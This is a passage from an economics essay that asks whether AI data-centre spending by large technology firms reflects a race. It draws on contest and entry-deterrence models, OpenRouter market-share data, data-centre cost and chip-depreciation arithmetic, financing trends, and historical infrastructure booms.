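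The comparison is inexact in other ways. The forecast covers one year, while a prize worth $1 trillion would presumably take many years to collect. A loser in Tullock's contest gets nothing for its money, but a company that loses in AI still owns data centres that it can rent out. The share of the prize that firms spend also depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. If cost rises with the γth power of effort, the share for n firms is (n − 1)/(γn), according to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026). With γ = 2, the same four firms would spend $375 billion in total.

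The contest model also implies that a company may still be in a race even if it spends more after a rival cuts back. Each firm in the example is racing by the strict definition, since without rivals it could win the prize for a token sum. Yet if one firm's three rivals halved their combined spending, from $562.5 billion to about $281 billion, that firm would do best to raise its own from $187.5 billion to about $249 billion, because each dollar would now improve its chances more.

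Total spending can also stay well below the value of the prize when a contest has many stages. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) examines a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of battles ahead. Total spending never gets close to the full value of the prize, however long the contest, because a firm that falls behind becomes discouraged and spends less. If a firm instead has to win a number of battles in a row, so that one loss erases its lead, total spending can approach the full value. The cost of a contest for AI leadership would therefore depend on how easily a firm can lose its lead.

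*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a contest model built specifically for AI. Three labs decide how much of their compute to spend on research during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months when they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The strength of the contest is again an assumption, because Gan set the reward for arriving early so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research. The labs' total compute also doubles every six months whatever they do, so the model covers how labs use data centres but not how many of them companies build.

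A firm may spend as much as it can even without a rival. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, the paper mentioned earlier that compares AI training with education, notes that Google planned $185 billion of AI capex for 2026 after a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025. He explains such spending by returns that rise exponentially with an AI model's skill. If each improvement is worth more than the last, a firm may want to invest until it can borrow no more. In this part of his analysis, a firm's earnings depend only on its own AI model's skill, not on its rivals'. Rivalry enters in a separate version, where part of the return comes from being better than average. If that part is a quarter, society gains only 75 cents for each dollar that a further improvement earns the firm, and firms invest too much.

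### Buying scarce inputs first

Rivals also compete for chips, electrical power and suitable land. Suppose two firms each want 60 servers this year but the manufacturer can make only 100. If it fills orders as they arrive, the first firm to order gets 60 and the other gets 40, so both have a reason to order before they are ready. If either dropped out, the other could order its 60 servers whenever it liked.

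This is racing in the strict sense, but the two firms still get 100 servers between them, whoever orders first. In the short run, a rush for scarce inputs brings orders forward and raises prices, so capital spending may rise much faster than compute. The rush increases capacity only later, if manufacturers respond by building more factories.

The mechanism works only if supply is slow to expand, suppliers honour reservations, and buyers have few good substitutes. AI computing seems to meet the first condition, since processors and memory are in tight supply and Microsoft has reported late deliveries. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a company with a global cloud platform and a profitable digital business can reserve scarce processors. It adds that European competition authorities have identified access to compute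 as a possible source of foreclosure, or shutting rivals out by controlling something they need.

Evidence of motive is much weaker. Alphabet's $924.4 billion of purchase commitments could reflect an attempt to secure supplies before others do, or a plan to serve a great many customers. There seems to be no public evidence that any of the four companies bought chips, power or land to keep them from a rival.

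### Capacity that keeps entrants out

An established firm may build more than it otherwise would to keep newcomers out. Michael Spence proposed in 1977 that a firm could do this by holding spare capacity, which it could use to flood the market if anyone entered. Avinash Dixit objected in 1980 that a newcomer would believe the threat only if the established firm would want to use that capacity after the newcomer entered.

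A small example meets Dixit's condition. Each unit of capacity costs $30, and the price is $120 minus one dollar for every unit on the market. A firm with no possible competitors builds 45 units and earns $2,025. Suppose a newcomer could enter by paying a set-up cost of $400. If the established firm still built 45 units, the newcomer would add 22.5 and make about $106 after the set-up cost. It would therefore enter, and the established firm's profit would fall to about $1,013. If the established firm built 50 units instead, the newcomer could do no better than add 20 and break even, so the established firm could keep the market to itself and earn $2,000. The threat to use all 50 units is credible because the firm has already paid for them and would earn the most by using them all even if the newcomer entered.

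The firm builds the five extra units because a rival could build, even though the rival never does. To cover this case, the counterfactual has to be that rivals could not build, not just that they have not built.

Established AI companies have a cost advantage over newcomers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, estimates that a company buying new computing capacity in 2026 faces a full cost about 3.2 times the floor set by older fleets of Nvidia H100 chips, whose owners have already paid for them. In the scenario, the ratio falls to about 1.9 in 2027, when a new generation of chips arrives, and rises again to between 3 and 4 by 2029–30. But any firm that bought equipment before prices rose has such an advantage, so it does not show that anyone built the fleets to deter entry. The advantage is also limited to existing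 capacity, because an incumbent that wants to expand has to buy new chips too.

Deterrence is a poor explanation of how the four largest companies treat one another, since all of them are already in the market and can afford to stay. Their building has not kept out CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, and Microsoft rents capacity from all three. The hyperscalers also rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models compete with some of the hyperscalers' own. A company trying to exclude competitors would be unlikely to rent them so much computing unless it expected to gain more from the rent than it lost to their products.

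### Defending a cloud or search business

A company with a profitable business has a reason to hold back new technology that would replace it. Suppose a search company earns 100 from search. An AI assistant would cost 60 to build and bring in 130, but its users would stop using search. With no rivals, the company would end up with 70 if it built the assistant and 100 if it did not, so it should not build it. If a rival launches an assistant, the company's search earnings fall to 20 unless it builds its own. Building one would give it revenue of 90, or 30 after the cost, so it now does better to build, although it is much worse off than before the rival's launch.

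The example applies only if AI replaces the old product and building lets the company keep enough customers. Google's search business may fit, since people can ask a chatbot many of the same questions. But Google's ad clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter of 2026, so there is no obvious sign of the feared collapse. The threat may have been exaggerated, or Google's spending may have warded it off.

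The cloud business fits this explanation less well. AI customers add to cloud revenue, and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% in the same quarter. Even a cloud company with no rivals would have good reason to serve that demand. Cahn's argument that cloud companies are defending a $250 billion market could still be right, because a customer who moves to a rival for AI may take its ordinary storage and databases along. Capex figures cannot show how often customers do this.

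### Business stealing in a model marketplace

The best measurements of business stealing in AI are of models. Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of rivals, a cartel and a planner appeared earlier, studied how quickly a model loses customers and who gains them. Their data come from OpenRouter, where a buyer can switch models by changing one line of text. They reconstructed weekly sales from OpenRouter's official data feed and 437 archived copies of its rankings. They then matched the sales to prices and test results from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking organisation. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Each version's abilities are fixed at release, so any loss of customers must come from changes around it.

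Zhang and colleagues measured how fast this happens by following each version's share of revenue from its fourth week on sale, when buyers have had time to adopt it. They counted a version as frontier if its capability was in the top tenth of those available when it appeared. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty. A year later it had about 4% left. The half-life was nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play, while revenue share in translation did not decline.

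When total spending is growing, a version's revenue falls less than its share of spending. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. If spending had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, that version would have earned 67% to 78% less.

Zhang and colleagues then worked out who had gained the lost share. They used a demand model in which buyers choose among versions by capability, price and other features, so a version can lose share only if it becomes less attractive or its alternatives become more attractive. As a baseline, they took versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, and assumed that their attractiveness had not changed either. For the 28 frontier versions that they could follow for a full year, newer versions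 from other developers accounted for 84% of the loss, the developer's own newer versions for 14%, and price cuts for almost none.

The four-fifths estimate depends more on the method than the twelve-week estimate does. The part of the loss attributed to rivals ranges from 76% to 90% with other age limits for the comparison group between 12 and 45 weeks, but falls to 53% with a limit of 52 weeks. If buyers tend to stay with one developer, the developer's own successor models account for about a third of the loss and rivals still account for 79%. These add up to more than 100% because other effects partly offset them. The effect also can't be seen simply by watching what happens after a release, because an incumbent's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared and by about 21% in the rare periods when none did.

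These figures also matter for preemption. After a release puts a developer ahead, its average lead over the other leading developers shrinks from 0.51 standard deviations of capability to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. Three developers each held more than 5% of revenue throughout the last year of the archived data, so a developer that comes second can still earn substantial revenue. The advantage of coming first lasts months, which gives developers a reason to keep releasing but would not justify the extreme haste of the two-firm example.

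### What "overinvestment" means here

By the planner benchmark, developers invest too much if an improved model takes more profit from rivals than it gives buyers in benefits they do not pay for. Zhang and colleagues put the ratio of that lost profit to those benefits at 0.74, which implies that developers have too little incentive to invest.

The ratio comes from market shares. In the last quarter of the archived data, three leading developers each hold 27% of the market. The remaining 19% belongs to outside alternatives, such as free and open models, whose suppliers make no profit. A developer that improves its model draws customers from the other 73% of the market. Rivals hold 54 percentage points of that, so 54/73, or 0.74, of its new customers come from rivals. The rest come from the outside alternatives, and their switch benefits buyers without taking profit from a rival.

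This calculation assumes that developers set the prices that are most profitable under the demand model. On that assumption, the ratio must be below 1 as long as anyone uses the outside alternatives, and the data determine only how far below. Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of estimates of buyers' price sensitivity and developers' profit margins, which gave ratios between 0.15 and 0.89. For the ratio to exceed 1 at a margin of 80%, buyers would have to be more sensitive to price than any of the study's sources suggests.

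The ratio also holds rivals' behaviour fixed, so Zhang and colleagues built the release game. In it, a developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of an equal rival raises its market share from 27% to 46%, and one that falls equally far behind drops to 14%. Each developer therefore prefers jumping ahead to keeping pace, and the two take turns in the lead. As a result, a cartel releases models less often than the competitors do and a planner releases them more often, as described earlier.

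So the same developers overinvest by the single-owner benchmark and underinvest by the planner benchmark. Investors who complain of overinvestment in AI usually mean the first, so anyone who uses the term should say whose gains and losses they are counting.

The result may not hold for data centres, partly because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, models and the hardware they run on are different assets with different lifespans. A data centre can run one model after another, and its owner may earn rent from whichever developer is ahead. When a new Claude model takes customers from an OpenAI model, a cloud company that hosts both may lose nothing. Faster releases increase demand for compute, but the study does not estimate by how much.

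OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its buyers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly, and OpenRouter does not include AI companies' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT.

The planner in the release game also ignores accidents. Gan's model includes the risk of a catastrophe, but its common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff without counting buyers' benefits or outsiders' losses. So neither model shows whether competition makes AI development too fast or too slow for society.

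## Whether the spending outruns the returns that can be expected

Premise 1 of the argument from spending to racing is that companies are spending more on AI computing than the industry's expected returns justify. The revenue a data centre has to earn can mostly be calculated, but whether it will earn that much depends on demand several years from now, which nobody knows.

### What a one-gigawatt campus has to earn

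A data centre pays for itself if its revenue covers its running costs, the loss in value of its buildings and equipment, and a return for the people who financed it:

annual revenue ≥ operating costs + depreciation + (cost of capital × money invested)

The last term is there because investors could have put their money elsewhere.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt (GW) of power costs about $41 billion. On his figures, about $28 billion of that pays for computing equipment and $13 billion for the buildings and power supply. Suppose that the buildings and power supply last 20 years and that investors require 10% a year. The charges before operating costs are then, in billions of dollars:

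| Life of the equipment | Depreciation, equipment | Depreciation, buildings and power | Return on $41 billion | Charge in the first year | Level annual charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 9.3 | 0.65 | 4.1 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| 5 years | 5.6 | 0.65 | 4.1 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6 years | 4.7 | 0.65 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

The first year costs the most because the equipment loses value over time, leaving less capital to earn a return on. The last column spreads the same cost evenly over each asset's life.

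Operating costs are small by comparison. A campus that drew its full gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 million megawatt-hours, which would cost $0.6 billion at an assumed price of $70 each. Staff and repairs would add to that. An owner whose revenue fell to $3 billion a year would therefore lose a great deal of money but should still keep the machines running, since switching them off would save only the operating costs.

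The table also shows that the first-year charge depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on the cost of capital. The charge rises by $3.7 billion if the equipment lasts three years instead of five, compared with $0.4 billion if the cost of capital rises by one percentage point.

### How long AI chips keep their value

Large technology companies spread the cost of their computing equipment over five or six years. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, argues that AI chips are useful for only one to three years. It cites an unnamed senior architect at Google, who thought heavily used processors last one to two years, or three at most. It also cites the pace of improvement in chips. Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100, released two years earlier, and the paper estimates that running a model on a three-year-old H100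 costs about five times as much as on the newer chip.

The claim about physical failure is hard to reconcile with the H100's record. The earlier scenario analysis of memory scarcity treats older H100 fleets as the industry's cost floor in 2026, four years after the chip came out, though many of those chips are less than four years old. The claim about obsolescence is better supported, but a fivefold difference in cost matters mainly to a buyer choosing between chips. An owner who has already paid for an H100 will keep using it as long as its output sells for more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

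Both sides can be partly right, because a chip can stay in use long after it has lost most of its value. Suppose a chip rents for $10,000 in its first year, the rent falls by 30% a year as better chips arrive, and running the chip costs $2,000 a year. The owner earns $8,000, then $5,000, $2,900, $1,400 and $400, and retires the chip after five years. A five-year accounting life matches the chip's working life, but by the end of the second year the chip has earned 73% of its lifetime earnings, while the accounts have written off only 40% of its cost. Reported profit is therefore too high in the early years and too low in the later ones. When a company doubles its purchases every year, most of its chips are in their early years, so its reported profits stay too high for as long as the boom lasts.

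How fast chip rents will fall is uncertain. The OECD found that the quality-adjusted price of text models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to Yicai's *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026). Chip rents need not fall as fast, because better software lets the same chip produce more.

Lenders have started to ask for protection against the risk that AI chips lose their value early. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion arrangement in which a new company will buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom backs the senior part of the financing by guaranteeing the equipment's residual value, Yicai reports. The lenders evidently did not want to carry all of that risk themselves.

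Estimates for the whole industry depend heavily on how long chips are assumed to last. The consultancy Bain & Company calculated in September 2025 that AI companies' annual revenue in 2030 would be about $800 billion less than they needed to fund their capital spending. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* assumes that chips last one to three years, which raises the shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion. Almost half of the larger figure comes from that assumption.

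### Revenue in late 2026

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and that Microsoft's Azure revenue grew by 48%. Demand for Amazon's cloud services was also high, particularly for AI. Microsoft's chief financial officer told analysts that the company still had more demand than it could meet. These results cover whole cloud businesses, not just AI.

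The AI developers are growing faster. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic says it had $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2025.

Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, one of the largest half-year losses of any company. The figure is misleading because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. In the third quarter the operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, according to Yicai.

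OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was about 50% more than in the second quarter, but that the operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. In October it also reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. That discrepancy is a reason to treat its forecasts for 2030 with some caution.

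Neither result shows whether data centres are profitable. A developer that breaks even has covered the rent on its computers, but the owner of those computers may have set the rent too low to recover $41 billion per gigawatt. A developer may also lose money because it spends heavily on research, even though its existing products make a profit.

Cloud companies also have order backlogs, which are revenue that customers have contracted to pay for services not yet delivered. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over the coming decade with six partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That averages about $52 billion a year, or about three-quarters of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, which is a heavy but not absurd commitment for a company of its present size.

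A large order doesn't guarantee that the customer can pay or that the supplier can deliver. The computing company Nscale has agreements with Anthropic worth up to about $44.6 billion. According to Yicai, Nscale disclosed in its September listing documents that it did not yet have binding commitments for the financing needed to fulfil them.

### Money from users and money from partners

Adding up the revenue of every AI company overstates what users pay, because the same dollar can pass through several companies. Suppose a user pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays a cloud company $60 of it, and the cloud company spends $40 of that on Nvidia chips. The three companies together report $200 in revenue, but the user has paid only $100.

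*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $75.2 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. That is nearly three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn by using AI in their own products. Even so, Nvidia's customers probably fund much of what they buy from it with money from their other businesses and from investors, who are paying now for sales they expect later.

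Some of the money spent on Nvidia's chips comes from Nvidia itself. In January 2026 Nvidia invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave, one of its main customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 in a cloud company and the cloud company spends it on chips, the chipmaker records a $10 sale although no user has paid anything. Such a sale is poor evidence of demand, even though the cloud company has the chips and the chipmaker has shares in the cloud company. Those shares will keep their value only if users eventually pay.

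The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has measured how common such links are. Yicai reports that in the bank's sample for 2021 to 2025, other companies in the AI supply chain provided 55.2% of the investment that American AI companies received, by disclosed value. Of the investment within the chain, 46.4% was between companies that already traded with each other. If both percentages are by value, about a quarter of all the investment came from existing suppliers or customers. That would be enough to exaggerate growth noticeably, but most of the investment would still have come from elsewhere.

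OpenAI's loss raises the same problem without any direct exchange of shares. Investors' money has to cover the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its costs, excluding non-cash costs such as pay in shares. When OpenAI spends that money on computing, the cloud companies' revenue grows just as it would if users had paid.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. This money comes from users, but one sale may count toward the revenue of both Anthropic and the cloud company.

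Direct estimates of what users pay are scarcer. MacCarthy cites one of $40 billion for consumer spending on AI in 2026, more than triple the previous year's. Businesses spend more than that, since they provide most of the demand.

### The revenue needed by 2032

Van Nieuwerburgh bases his national estimate on the cost of a single campus. In a March 2026 draft, he multiplied $41 billion per gigawatt by 200 GW of announced and planned American capacity to get $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, that was 2.8% of American output a year, assuming the economy grew 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. By September, his estimate was $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of output a year. It covers 183 GW that he expects companies to complete by 2032, plus spending before then on another 118 GW that they would finish later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion,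 leaving about $2.8 trillion for the unfinished projects.

The total grew by a quarter in six months while the cost of a campus stayed the same, so it depends on which projects one counts. MacCarthy mentions that developers sometimes ask several utilities to supply power for the same data centre, and that companies cancelled $260 billion worth of American projects in 2026. On the other hand, multiplying capacity by construction cost leaves out the cost of replacing chips. If chips last five years, those installed in 2026 will need replacing in 2031.

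To earn a 10% return, the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year by 2032, roughly 9% of American output, according to Brown (2026) in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*. Van Nieuwerburgh compares this with the roughly $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Schneider (2026) reports in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* that revenue would have to grow by about 80% a year.

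Both developers have recently grown faster than that, but they would have to sustain the required rate for six years, which would multiply their present revenue by 37. The starting point is also too low because it leaves out AI revenue at every other company. If the industry already earned $300 billion a year, it would need to grow by only 52% a year, though that is still very fast for an industry of that size.

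The research firm Gartner reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It calculated that American AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and earn 12%, but could expect less than $3.6 trillion, according to Yicai. This supports premise 1 more directly than a comparison with present revenue, since it compares the revenue needed with a forecast. But it depends on the forecast being accurate, and revenue that can grow twelvefold in a year is difficult to forecast.

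### Railways and telecoms

The planned AI spending would be larger, relative to the economy, than any earlier American infrastructure boom. Schneider, citing the September paper, puts the next largest, the railways of the late 19th century, at 2.2% of output a year, and the interstate highways and the telecoms expansion of the 1990s at a little over 1% each. The March draft gave 2.4% for railways, 1.6% for highways and 0.8% for telecoms, so the historical figures are uncertain too, but the AI figure is larger than the railway figure in both versions. However, most of the AI figure is a projection, while the railway and telecoms figures are for money actually spent.

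The railway and telecoms booms both ended badly for investors. Telecoms companies had about $1 trillion of debt when their boom collapsed, and 23 of them went bankrupt. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, who wrote a book on the railway boom of the 1870s, says his research makes him afraid of the AI buildout (Ahamed 2026, *The AI spending boom terrifies me*).

These cases show that investors can collectively overestimate the profits from a technology that turns out to be extremely useful. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember the booms that crashed.

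An AI crash would also leave different assets behind than the telecoms bust did. The optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s lasted for decades, so newcomers could buy it cheaply after the bust and build businesses on it. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that AI chips would be obsolete too soon for this to happen again. That argument applies to the two-thirds of the spending that goes on computing equipment. The buildings and power connections would outlast a crash, and a later owner could fill them with new chips.

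### Falling free cash flow and outside money

The large technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of their own earnings, but those earnings no longer cover the cost. The five main hyperscalers, including Oracle, spent about $97 billion on capex in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their total to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion in a year. The rating agency S&P expects Meta's free cash flow to be −$71 billion in 2027 and has given the company's credit rating a negative outlook, according to Yicai.

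A company that builds a growing number of profitable data centres each year may have negative free cash flow until it slows down, so negative free cash flow does not mean that the investments are bad. But the company now has to persuade lenders, as well as its own managers, that the investments are good. Morgan Stanley estimates that hyperscalers' extra computing will require about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that more than half will come from outside investors. Yicai, citing research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that AI-related companies' share of investment-grade corporate bond issues in the United States rose from about 2% in 2023 to about 10% in the first half of 2026.

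Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is one of the joint ventures described earlier. Meta sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion towards a total cost of about $30 billion. The campus will have about 2 GW of capacity. Buildings and power for 2 GW would cost about $26 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, so the $30 billion probably does not include most of the chips.

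The venture pays 6.58% on its debt, at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid if it had borrowed the money itself. Over the life of the bond, the difference comes to more than $5 billion, which Meta will pay through its rent. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. It has also agreed to five four-year leases instead of one 20-year lease, and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves and the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to make up the difference.

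The deal is only weak evidence that Meta doubts future demand. A company sure of its needs until 2049 would have little use for the right to leave in 2033, but Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta benefits mainly through its share price, because investors value it more like a software company than an owner of infrastructure.

Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that the companies were so "gung-ho" that higher interest rates would not deter much of the building, according to Brown. In the example above, an extra percentage point raised the first-year charge on a campus by only 4%, so even a careful company would rarely cancel a project because of it. Building despite higher rates is therefore little evidence that the companies are ignoring returns.

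### A shortage now and a possible glut later

MacCarthy argues that companies will build more data centres than their customers need, although he accepts there is a shortage today. Van Nieuwerburgh also expects oversupply and a collapse in prices "sooner or later", as in property cycles.

The shortage does not refute this. Data centres take years to plan and build, so companies have to guess what demand will be when the centres open. Suppose demand for computing is 100 today and companies expect it to grow by 50% a year. They will build enough capacity to meet demand of 225 in two years. If demand grows by 20% a year instead, it will reach only 144, and more than a third of the capacity will be idle even though demand never fell. Owners will then cut prices, because renting out capacity at any price above its small operating costs earns more than leaving it idle.

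A shortage of computing also depends on what AI developers charge. If they sell their services below cost and cover the difference with investors' money, they will need more computing than they would if users paid the full cost. OpenAI's losses make this a reasonable worry, but Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its costs and it still wants more capacity, which lessens the worry.

The forecasts, however, give little sign that a glut is close. Morgan Stanley expects demand for 56 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027 and 86 GW in 2028, but expects companies to supply only 51 GW and 68 GW. The shortfall would therefore grow from 5 GW to 18 GW. MacCarthy cites these figures himself, and they suggest that the glut he predicts would come after 2028, unless demand falls below the forecast sooner. Local opposition may delay it further. Texas and New York have halted the construction of new AI data centres,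 although the research firm SemiAnalysis still expects capacity to double in 2027.

### What companies could reasonably expect

Premise 1 is about what companies could expect when they committed the money, so neither today's losses nor a crash in 2030 would prove it. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus would earn $20 billion a year after operating costs if demand for AI takes off, and $4 billion if it does not. I made up these earnings figures, but the costs come from the table above. With equipment that lasts five years, the campus has to earn $8.9 billion a year on average, so it is worth building if the chance that demand takes off is above 31%. A company that put the chance at 40% should build, even though it would probably lose money. If the equipment lasts only three years, the chance has to be above 55%.

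Someone can therefore agree with MacCarthy that a glut is the most likely outcome and still reject premise 1. The dispute over chips matters because, in this example, it determines whether a company needs to think success is likely or only possible.

Market prices give some idea of what investors expect. Two days before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic estimated an offer price of $70 to $78 a share in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares closed on the first day at just over $97, 17% above the final offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The offer price must therefore have been about $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Bond investors were much more cautious about CoreWeave, some of whose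 bonds yielded about 16% in October.

High share prices and high bond yields can exist together if investors think the possible outcomes range from enormous profits to default, because shareholders benefit from the best outcomes while lenders receive at most interest and principal. The two companies' very different businesses and debts also make these prices less contradictory. Wang and Chen similarly conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They warn that a price may look too high only because the analyst's model leaves out opportunities for growth.

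Anthropic's share price is still an imperfect guide to the industry's return. Part of its expected profit may come at rivals' expense, and investors could be right about Anthropic even if the owners of its data centres never earn 10%. AI revenue can also replace older revenue. Chittum reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and that some investors blame AI. If they are right, the industry would have earned part of its AI revenue anyway.

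Premise 1 is more plausible for the spending planned up to 2032 than for the machines that companies bought in 2026. Equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus, and equipment that starts running at the beginning of 2027 would spend its first two years in the shortage that Morgan Stanley forecasts. Even if the equipment lasts only three years, as critics claim, it would have a fair chance of paying for itself. Campuses that open in 2030 or later are much riskier, because they need the industry's revenue to grow by roughly 50% to 80% a year until then, and Gartner's forecast suggests slower growth. But companies that thought the chance was good enough to justify building would not have been obviously unreasonable, and most of them can still cancel or delay those later campuses.

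## Whether ordinary motives explain the spending

A company that believed AI might soon do a large share of the world's paid work could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing without considering its rivals. It could also want much of that computing for other purposes, such as renting it to cloud customers or choosing which videos to show people. Together, these motives could explain a great deal of the spending without a race.

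### A bet on AI doing paid work

The prize is very large. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year. If more compute brings AI closer to doing that work, a modest chance of success may justify an enormous outlay. How modest depends on assumptions such as these:

- Outlay: investors spend $3 trillion, close to Morgan Stanley's estimate for the hyperscalers from 2025 to 2028.
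- Success: AI does half of all paid work, worth $25 trillion a year at present wages.
- Timing: the income begins in the sixth year and lasts for ten years.
- Discount rate: 10% a year.
- Failure: the investors lose everything they spent.

If the bet succeeds, the work that AI does is worth about $95.4 trillion in today's money. Investors keep only part of that as profit, so their expected gain is:

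expected gain = probability of success × share captured × $95.4 trillion − $3 trillion

In trillions of dollars, this comes to:

| Probability of success | Investors capture 10% | Investors capture 25% | Investors capture 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −2.5 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| 10% | −2.0 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| 20% | −1.1 | +1.8 | +6.5 |
| 40% | +0.8 | +6.5 | +16.1 |

The bet is worth making if the probability of success multiplied by the share of the value that investors capture exceeds about 3.1%. Investors who expect to keep half of the value need a 6% chance of success, while those who expect to keep a tenth need a 31% chance. Investors therefore have to estimate the share they will keep as well as how capable AI will become.

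The example overstates the loss from failure, since data centres can earn ordinary revenue even if AI never does half of all work. If that revenue recovered half of the outlay in every case, the chances needed would halve, to 3% and 16%. But the example also overstates the gain from success, because the price of the work would fall once AI could do it cheaply.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that most of the value AI models create has so far gone to their users. He says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing, which costs it $10 million to $15 million. On those figures, the owner of the computers receives 20% to 30% of the developer's revenue and has to pay for the data centre out of that. A company that only rents out computers will probably capture a share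 near the left of the table. Alphabet, which also develops and sells models, might keep more.

### Whether the bet justifies haste

A large enough prize gives even a company with no rivals a reason to hurry, though Cahn thought that the only AI company in the world would take its time. Suppose one owner controls the whole industry, has a 20% chance of success and would capture 25% of the value. Its expected payoff is $4.8 trillion on an outlay of $3 trillion, a net gain of $1.8 trillion. Delaying the whole project by a year would cost the owner about $160 billion at a 10% discount rate.

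Waiting would also save money. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If equipment makes up two-thirds of the spending, the same computing would cost about $2.5 trillion after a one-year wait. That saving is larger than the cost of the delay, so the sole owner should wait. It should build at once only if its expected payoff exceeds about $7.6 trillion, which would require a 32% chance of success instead of 20%.

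An expected payoff between $3 trillion and $7.6 trillion would justify the spending, but not building immediately. A company that expects a payoff in that range and still builds immediately needs another reason, such as customers who are already waiting or a fear that someone else will get there first. The comparison assumes that chips would keep improving if the sole owner stopped buying them, but they might not, since chipmakers pay for their research from sales revenue.

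### How the GATE model works

GATE, short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, applies similar reasoning to the whole world economy. Epoch AI released it in March 2025. A single imaginary planner makes every decision and tries to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time. In outline, the model in *GATE* (2025) runs as follows:

1. Investment: the planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI hardware, research into better chips, research into better algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories.
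2. Compute: new hardware adds to the stock of compute. Better chip designs improve only the hardware bought afterwards, but better algorithms make the whole stock more productive. Expanding very quickly costs extra.
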